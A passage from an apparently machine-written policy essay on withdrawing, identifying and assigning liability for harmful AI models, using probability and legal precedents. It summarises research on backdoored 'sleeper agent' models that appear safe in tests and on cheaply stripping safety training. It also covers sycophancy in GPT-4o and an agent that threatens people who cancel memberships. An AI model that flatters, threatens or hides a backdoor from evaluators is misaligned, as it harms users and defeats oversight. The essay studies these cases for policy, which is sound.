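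In Grok's case, the evidence was public because users were posting the images on the social network X. The governments restored access after its owner limited image generation and promised to stop edits that showed real people in revealing clothes. They had used the blocks to obtain specific safeguards, without needing to know whether the fault came from the model's training or from missing filters.

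OpenAI's rollback of its GPT-4o update was the fastest and most precise of the three. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 after good test results and early user ratings, although some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. After complaints, OpenAI first changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, then began replacing the model on 28 April, which took about a day. Customers lost very little because the faulty version was only days old and a working predecessor was ready. A developer would find it much harder to remove a model that had been in use for a year.

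### Copies that nobody can recall

A host can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. If a developer also offers the model through several cloud companies, each of those companies has to switch it off too. The deployer can't then keep the model running, because it never had a copy of the weights.

Open-weight models are harder to withdraw because nobody can collect all the copies on private computers. In January 2025, Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over its handling of personal data. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so people could still download them, and American companies were soon hosting the model too. One of them, Perplexity, released a version retrained to remove Chinese censorship. A withdrawal order can still make the original developer stop supplying copies, and large download sites can remove theirs, which makes the model harder for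 casual users to find.

The AI Act doesn't solve this problem. Its definitions of "withdrawal" and "recall" cover only AI systems, even though Article 93 uses the same words for models. The Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the return or disabling of a system. If the same definition applies to models, a developer could presumably comply by making a serious attempt, even if thousands of copies survived.

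Later changes to an open-weight model can also undo a safety fix. In 2023, Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power the original took, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A modification this cheap would fall far below that threshold, so the person who made it would have none of a model developer's duties.

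### Successors and new names

A developer might withdraw one model and release a similar one under another name. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that developers can say they have shut down that model and now use a different one. He thinks it is more important to ask which powers could prevent the next incident.

The EU guidelines partly close this gap. Orrick explains that everything the original developer makes from one large pre-training run counts as the same model, including fine-tuned versions. OpenAI therefore couldn't escape an order against a model by fine-tuning and renaming it, but it could by training a new model from scratch, even with much the same data and methods.

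A new model can also inherit a fault from an old one through training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the same base model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect didn't appear when the two models had different base models, so it is most worrying within one developer's family of models.

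An order that names only "Model X" is easy to avoid. A better order would identify the weights by their hash, cover every model the developer derived from them, and require any replacement to pass a test for the original fault before release. Being this specific would also protect the developer from a vague order that covers harmless products.

### What a withdrawal costs

Many customers may depend on a model that has harmed only a few people. After the Fable order, the law firm Baker McKenzie advised companies to plan for a model becoming unavailable. A business can switch suppliers, but it has to retest its agents because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. Some people become attached to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within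 days.

The replacement may also be worse. Suppose a model causes two harmful incidents per million tasks, and its developer withdraws it. Half the work moves to a safer model with one incident per million, and the other half to a model with weak safeguards and five. The new average is

½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3 incidents per million.

Even if people use agents 20% less as a result, incidents will still rise, to 2.4 for every million tasks that people used to run. A regulator should therefore find out where customers are likely to go before it orders a withdrawal, especially if some might switch to running an open-weight model privately.

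Companies may be less willing to report incidents if they expect to lose a valuable model. The Commission can fine a developer that hides a serious incident, but only if it discovers the incident. A regulator could reduce this problem by withdrawing models only for serious unresolved risks and counting prompt reporting in the developer's favour.

### Keeping the weights as evidence

If the developer deletes a model's weights, nobody can replay the incident with that model or test whether a proposed fix would have worked. A person who sues a year later may lose important evidence, and so may a developer that wants to show its model wasn't at fault. OpenAI kept the weights of its July prototype, so these tests remain possible.

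Storing a model's weights is cheap. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, with few exceptions, for as long as the company exists.

The main argument for deletion is that someone could steal the weights or put the model back into use. Deletion may also be the right remedy when a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, as in the FTC's cases. If the concern is the model's behaviour, a regulator could instead order the developer to encrypt the weights and give an outside body part of the key, so that neither could run the model alone. The developer could delete the weights after investigations and lawsuits had ended. Until then, it would also have to keep the model's settings, filters and instructions so that the model's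 behaviour could be replayed.

### Narrower steps

A regulator or developer can often reduce the danger without removing the model. Each option has its own weakness:

| Step | Where it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool or internet access | Agents that attack outside computers | Useful agents may need the same access |
| Limiting who can use the model | Dangerous skills with some legitimate uses | The host has to know who its users are |
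| Adding filters or approval steps | Known kinds of harmful output or action | People may find ways round them |
| Retraining | A fault that appears with many deployers | The fault may survive or return |
| Returning to an earlier version | A fault that arrived with an update | The earlier version may have other faults |

Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem. This would have been a sensible response to OpenAI's tests, where the agents were not supposed to have internet access. The developer would have to block the connection outside the model, because the model may not follow an instruction to stay offline.

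Limiting who can use a model works best if the host has already checked users' identities. The host can then keep a hacking model available to security teams it knows while blocking anonymous accounts. The Fable order shows how badly a sudden limit can work without these checks.

It is hard to know whether retraining a model has removed a fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, some became better at recognising the real trigger, so they appeared safe in tests that did not include it.

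Most faults probably don't depend on such a hidden trigger, but a developer that has retrained a model should still test it in the situation where the harm occurred, as well as on standard safety questions. For the gym's agent, the developer would replay the cancellation conversation a few hundred times with the original settings file. Until the new version passes, the developer can offer an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or block the agent from messaging people who have cancelled.

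## How certain must the identification be?

A regulator that retires the wrong model takes a useful product away from its customers and leaves the harmful one in use. No test can rule out this mistake, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. That should depend on the remedy, because wrongly suspending a model for a week does far less damage than wrongly retiring it.

### How much a match proves

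Suppose a test has a 95% chance of matching the responsible model (the one the agent ran on) and a 1% chance of wrongly matching any other model. If an investigator tests one of 100 equally likely candidates and gets a match, the probability that it is the responsible model is about 49%, not the 99% that the 1% false-match rate might suggest.

To see why, imagine 10,000 investigations like this. In 100 of them, the investigator tests the responsible model and gets 95 matches. In the other 9,900, the investigator tests a different model and gets 99 false matches. So only 95 of the 194 matches are correct.

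With three candidates, the same match is much more likely to be correct. In 300 investigations, the investigator tests the guilty model 100 times and gets 95 matches, and tests an innocent one 200 times and gets two. So 95 of the 97 matches, or 98%, are correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the tempting mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy. People confuse the chance that an innocent suspect would match with the chance that a matching suspect is innocent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability, avoids the confusion and is easiest to use with odds:

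odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the responsible model matches than a model that isn't responsible, here 0.95/0.01 = 95. With 100 candidates, a match raises the odds that the matched model is responsible from 1:99 to 95:99. With three candidates, it raises them from 1:2 to 95:2.

Shortening the list of candidates usually helps more than slightly improving the test:

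| Candidates | False matches per innocent model | Confidence after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 10 | 1% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 98% |

To reach 98% confidence with 100 candidates, researchers would have to make false matches about fifty times rarer. A software firm's invoices might instead cut the list to two or three models in a day, and the log search that Chocron and colleagues propose could leave only one. If the 30,599 possible models that follow from Cebrian and colleagues' formula were all equally likely, a match would give only 0.3% confidence.

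A short list of candidates also helps when nobody knows the test's error rate precisely. If researchers tried the test on 100 innocent models and one matched, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. With 100 candidates, confidence after a match could then range from 15% to 97%, while with three it would be at least about 90%.

### Lessons from forensic evidence

Courts have struggled with this kind of evidence for decades, and their mistakes are instructive. In 2008, California police identified John Puckett as a suspect in a 1972 killing by searching 338,000 DNA profiles. His was the only match, and an expert said that about one in 1.1 million men would have his profile. The defence's expert multiplied this frequency by the size of the database and argued that the chance of a match with somebody was about one in three.

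Other scholars replied that a search also clears everyone who doesn't match, so a single match in a database of everybody in the world would be extremely strong evidence. Similarly, if an investigator tests all 100 candidate models and only one matches, confidence that it is responsible rises from 49% to 95%. However, at least one model that isn't responsible will match in about 63% of these full searches. If two models match, each is about 49% likely to be the responsible one.

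A single match is also weaker evidence if the list of candidate models may be incomplete. If there is a 20% chance that the agent ran on an unlisted model, such as an unreleased prototype, confidence in the match falls from 95% to 76%.

Investigators who combine several tests need to check that the tests don't share the same errors. In a 1960s robbery trial in Los Angeles, the prosecution multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible to argue that only one couple in 12 million would have them all. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because men with beards often have moustaches too and the frequencies had no reliable basis.

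Two independent tests of a model, each with a likelihood ratio of 95, would have a combined ratio of 9,025. With 100 candidates, a match on both would give 99% confidence. But a fine-tuned copy of the responsible model might well match on both tests too, so the second match would do little to rule out that copy.

The British case of Sally Clark shows the danger of considering only one explanation. A paediatrician told the jury that the chance of two babies in a family like hers dying of natural causes was one in 73 million, and the jury convicted her of murdering her two sons. An appeal court later overturned the conviction. The figure was wrongly calculated as if the deaths were independent. The jury also needed to know how rare it is for a mother to murder two babies, which may be even rarer than two natural deaths. Similarly, showing that a strange message is very unlikely to come from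 any other model proves little if the message is equally unlikely to come from the suspected one.

Even a perfect DNA match doesn't prove that the person who left the trace committed the crime, and identifying the model involved doesn't prove that its training was at fault. If an investigator is 98% sure that a particular model was involved, and 60% sure that its training was at fault if it was, the probability that both are true is about 59%. A regulator who checked each finding separately against a 50% standard could accept two independent findings that are each 70% likely, even though the probability that both are true is only 49%.

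Not all judges welcome such calculations. England's Court of Appeal criticised a judge's use of probabilities in a 2018 family case. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a mathematician and a High Court judge, reply that the laws of probability help courts avoid contradictions, though they don't think good fact-finding requires a formal calculation. The same seems true of identifying a responsible model. The figures will often be rough, but the calculation can still expose a conclusion that the evidence can't support.

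### When to act

The next step is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model is guilty, in the fuller sense that it was involved and will go on causing harm because of its training. Let h be the net benefit of restricting a guilty model, and c the net cost of restricting an innocent one. A restriction is worthwhile on average if

p × h > (1 − p) × c.

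Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (c + h) > c, so the regulator should act when

p > c/(c + h).

In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013) derives an equivalent rule for decisions about future conduct, such as granting licences and approving drugs. He points out that an authority may be right to refuse a licence for a nuclear power plant even if the probability of a disaster is small.

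The figures below are invented, but they show why a regulator might reasonably suspend a model on weak evidence and still refuse to retire it:

| | One-week suspension | Permanent retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the model is innocent (c) | $1 million | $90 million |
| Benefit if the model is guilty (h) | $9 million | $10 million |
| Probability needed | 10% | 90% |
| Average result at 49% | Gain of $3.9 million | Loss of $41 million |
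| Average result at 98% | Gain of $8.8 million | Gain of $8 million |

The suspension prevents a lot of harm relative to the burden it imposes because it covers the days before anyone has found a fix. Retirement would burden customers far more and would prevent only the later harm that filters and retraining missed. If the developer couldn't fix the model, retirement would prevent more harm, so a lower probability that the identification is correct would be enough to justify it.

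A suspension also gives investigators time to search logs and shorten the list of candidates. By the end of the week, their confidence that they have identified the right model might have risen from 49% to 98% or fallen to almost zero, making it much easier to decide whether to retire it.

If two models match and each is 49% likely to be responsible, the rule supports suspending both. But suspending both might do more than twice as much harm as suspending one, because customers couldn't switch from one to the other.

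Fines need a different calculation because their main purpose is to influence what companies do in future. According to Kaplow, a court that accepts weaker evidence will deter more harmful conduct but also discourage more useful conduct. For example, a developer that expected to be fined for harm caused by other companies' models might decide not to release a useful model of its own.

### What the law requires

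Legal standards of proof are roughly equivalent to fixed thresholds, although courts rarely put numbers on them. The percentages for the last three standards are Kaplow's illustrations:

| Standard | Where courts use it | Rough probability | Implied cost of wrongly acting, compared with wrongly doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim relief | Temporary orders before trial | No fixed figure | Depends on the case |
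| Balance of probabilities | Most civil claims | Over 50% | The same |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some weighty US civil decisions, such as committing someone to hospital | Over 75% | 3 times as high |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | Over 90–95% | 9–19 times as high |

In the example above, retirement needs about as much certainty as a criminal conviction. A civil court might still require only a 51% probability that the model was involved. The court would then have to guard against a rash retirement when choosing the remedy, since a judge deciding whether to grant an injunction also weighs the hardship to both sides.

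The test for interim relief comes closest to the decision rule. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge should grant a temporary injunction only if the harm from wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the plaintiff's chance of winning, exceeds the harm from wrongly granting it, multiplied by the defendant's chance. This is the same inequality, and it could justify an order for a plaintiff with much less than a 50% chance. Posner said he was summarising the existing test, but Will, in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, called the method novel. Will noted that critics thought it took away judges' customary discretion, and said that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards.

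Lawyers also disagree about what the balance of probabilities means. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) argues that a court should compare the probabilities of the two sides' accounts instead of requiring more than 50%. With 100 candidates, the suspect model is 49% likely to be responsible after a match, and each of the other 99 is about 0.5% likely. The claimant would lose under a 50% rule, but could win if the court compared the suspect with each of the others separately. That comparison might be acceptable for dividing a loss, but it is a poor reason to retire a model when there is a 51% chance that one of the others was responsible.

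These thresholds don't apply everywhere. According to *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, use a higher and less precise standard than common-law systems. The same evidence might therefore win a case in London but not in Paris.

### What the accused company should be able to check

When a test identifies the wrong model, that model's developer may be the only party that knows why. Any developer whose model is identified should therefore have notice of the accusation, access to the test, a chance to have someone else repeat it, and a right of appeal.

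The notice should include the harmful output, the list of candidates, the cut-off for a match and the measured error rates. It should also say whether the investigator chose the cut-off before seeing the results, because an investigator can nearly always produce a match by trying enough cut-offs. If the US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 was as vague as the company says, it fell well short of this.

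Access is harder to arrange when a test depends on a secret, such as a watermark key. The EU's rules for fining model developers offer a possible solution. After sending a developer its preliminary findings, the European Commission must generally show the full file to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer. They may not share what they read, even with the developer. The same arrangement could let an expert check a watermark without revealing the key to the developer.

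A second laboratory should repeat the test on new messages, or use a different method, because running the same test on the same messages may only repeat any error in the first result. It would help to mix the harmful messages with others from known models and not tell the laboratory which are which. The laboratory also shouldn't depend on the accused company or its competitors. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who isn't independent.

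These rights are weaker in an emergency. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, so the developer may not yet have seen the file or used its 21 days to reply. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that model developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules. Under those rules, a company normally gets at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, called for stronger rights of defence in the draft procedure.

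A delayed hearing is easier to defend for a short suspension than for a recall. An emergency order should therefore expire after a week or two unless the authority produces better evidence. In Posner's case, the company that obtained the injunction had to post a $5 million bond to compensate the other side if the order was wrong. If a private claimant gets a developer's model suspended, a similar bond could compensate the developer, though it wouldn't normally compensate the model's customers.

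### When nobody can identify the maker

Courts sometimes let an injured person win without identifying who caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a shot hit a man in the eye. Nobody could tell who had fired it. The court held both liable for the full damages unless one could prove the shot wasn't his.

Suppose the gym's software firm used only two suppliers, and both developers had carelessly sold models that threatened people. The gym member's case would then be quite similar to *Summers*. But if only one had been careless, the *Summers* rule wouldn't apply, because it depended on both hunters having done something wrong.

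The rule also works badly when many companies could be responsible. Mosk (1980), in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, refused to apply it unchanged to women's claims over DES, a drug their mothers had taken. About 200 companies had made DES and only five were defendants in the appeal, so possibly none of the five had made the pills. Under the market-share rule that came out of the case, a company pays only its market share of the damages, and it can still avoid liability by proving it didn't make the pills. The claimants had already dropped one company because it proved it hadn't made DES until after the plaintiff was born.

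Justice Richardson dissented in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* because the plaintiffs could win damages without showing that any of the defendants had probably caused their injuries. He added that the defendants were no more able to disprove causation than the plaintiffs were to prove it. This second objection is weaker for hosted models, because a host with good logs can often show that its model wasn't involved.

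Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers market-share liability among the existing doctrines that might apply to AI. The main obstacle is that models, unlike DES pills, aren't interchangeable. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, proposes proportional liability for products that differ. One way to apply this to models is to multiply each model's share of use by how often it causes the harm:

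| Model | Share of use | Threats per 1,000 conversations | Liability by market share | Liability by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 30% | 21% |
| C | 20% | 3 | 20% | 43% |

This may work better for models than for most products, because testers can run every candidate in the same situation and count the threats. They would still need reliable figures on how much deployers use each model for that kind of work, and developers would have to disclose most of those figures.

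Statistics can also help a group of victims when the model is known but the cause of each injury isn't. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that courts could prove some AI harms and assign remedies for the group as a whole. For example, if a model sent 900 threats where a reasonable substitute would have sent 300, its developer could pay for 600 and divide the money among all 900 recipients. Each would get two-thirds of the usual compensation, and nobody would have to work out which threats were the extra ones.

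It would often be simpler to put the burden of proof on whoever should have kept the records. In *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 California case, a patient was injured while unconscious during surgery. The court required the doctors and nurse to explain what had happened because he couldn't. Someone harmed by an agent is in a similar position, but unlike the surgical staff, the companies behind the agent may never have dealt with one another.

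The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill, takes this approach. It would require developers of the most advanced models to keep test results, incident reports and logs of model behaviour for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce the relevant records, a court could assume that the records would have hurt its case. A developer who blamed somebody else's changes to the model would have to prove that those changes caused the harm. This would give companies a good reason to keep logs, but a court should hold missing records against a company only if it could have kept them, and developers of open-weight models often can't.

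Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law should adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, where courts can infer a defect from the way a product failed. A victim wouldn't have to show what went wrong in training, but she may still need to know whose model malfunctioned.

All these rules are about who pays. A court can order a developer to pay 43% of a loss, but it can't partly retire a model.

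### Restricting models because of what tests show

A regulator could avoid much of the identification problem by restricting models that prove dangerous in tests, whether or not they caused a particular harm. The regulation of the drug DES is a good precedent. According to the complaint in *Sindell*, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered companies in 1971 to stop marketing it to prevent miscarriages. The agency had to know that DES was dangerous, but not which company had made the pills a particular woman took.

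Tests have other advantages over investigations. They can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt, and a developer that disputes the result can ask for another test, whereas nobody can repeat a past incident exactly. A rule based on tests also applies equally to every model with the same fault, but a developer can escape a rule based on identification if its model happens to leave no trace.

The main argument against relying on tests is that they may not predict what a model will do in use. OpenAI's experiments after the July attack suggested that a model can be far less dangerous with a product's normal instructions and software around it. A restriction based on tests of the bare model could therefore deprive people of a reasonably safe product. Training can also produce a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, so a dangerous model could escape restriction. The Future of Life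 Institute's bill would partly address these problems by having courts consider whether the developer tested its controls under realistic conditions and repeated the tests after major changes.

Turning a test result into a probability of harm is also hard. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 million and prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. Under the decision rule, the regulator should act if the chance of the disaster is more than about 1%. But experts might disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 0.1%, and they can't settle the disagreement with a few thousand test runs if the disaster has never happened. Developers may also test less thoroughly if every danger they find can lead to a restriction, so a regulator would need to run some of the tests itself.

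Testers can make their tests more realistic by recreating an actual incident. In the gym's case, they could run the same conversation with both suppliers' models. Suppose one model made threats in 9% of runs and the other in 3%. If the limit were 1%, the regulator could bar both models from this kind of work until their developers fixed them, without deciding which one wrote to the member. One developer would face a restriction even though its model hadn't sent the threats, but that model could still threaten the next person who tried to cancel.
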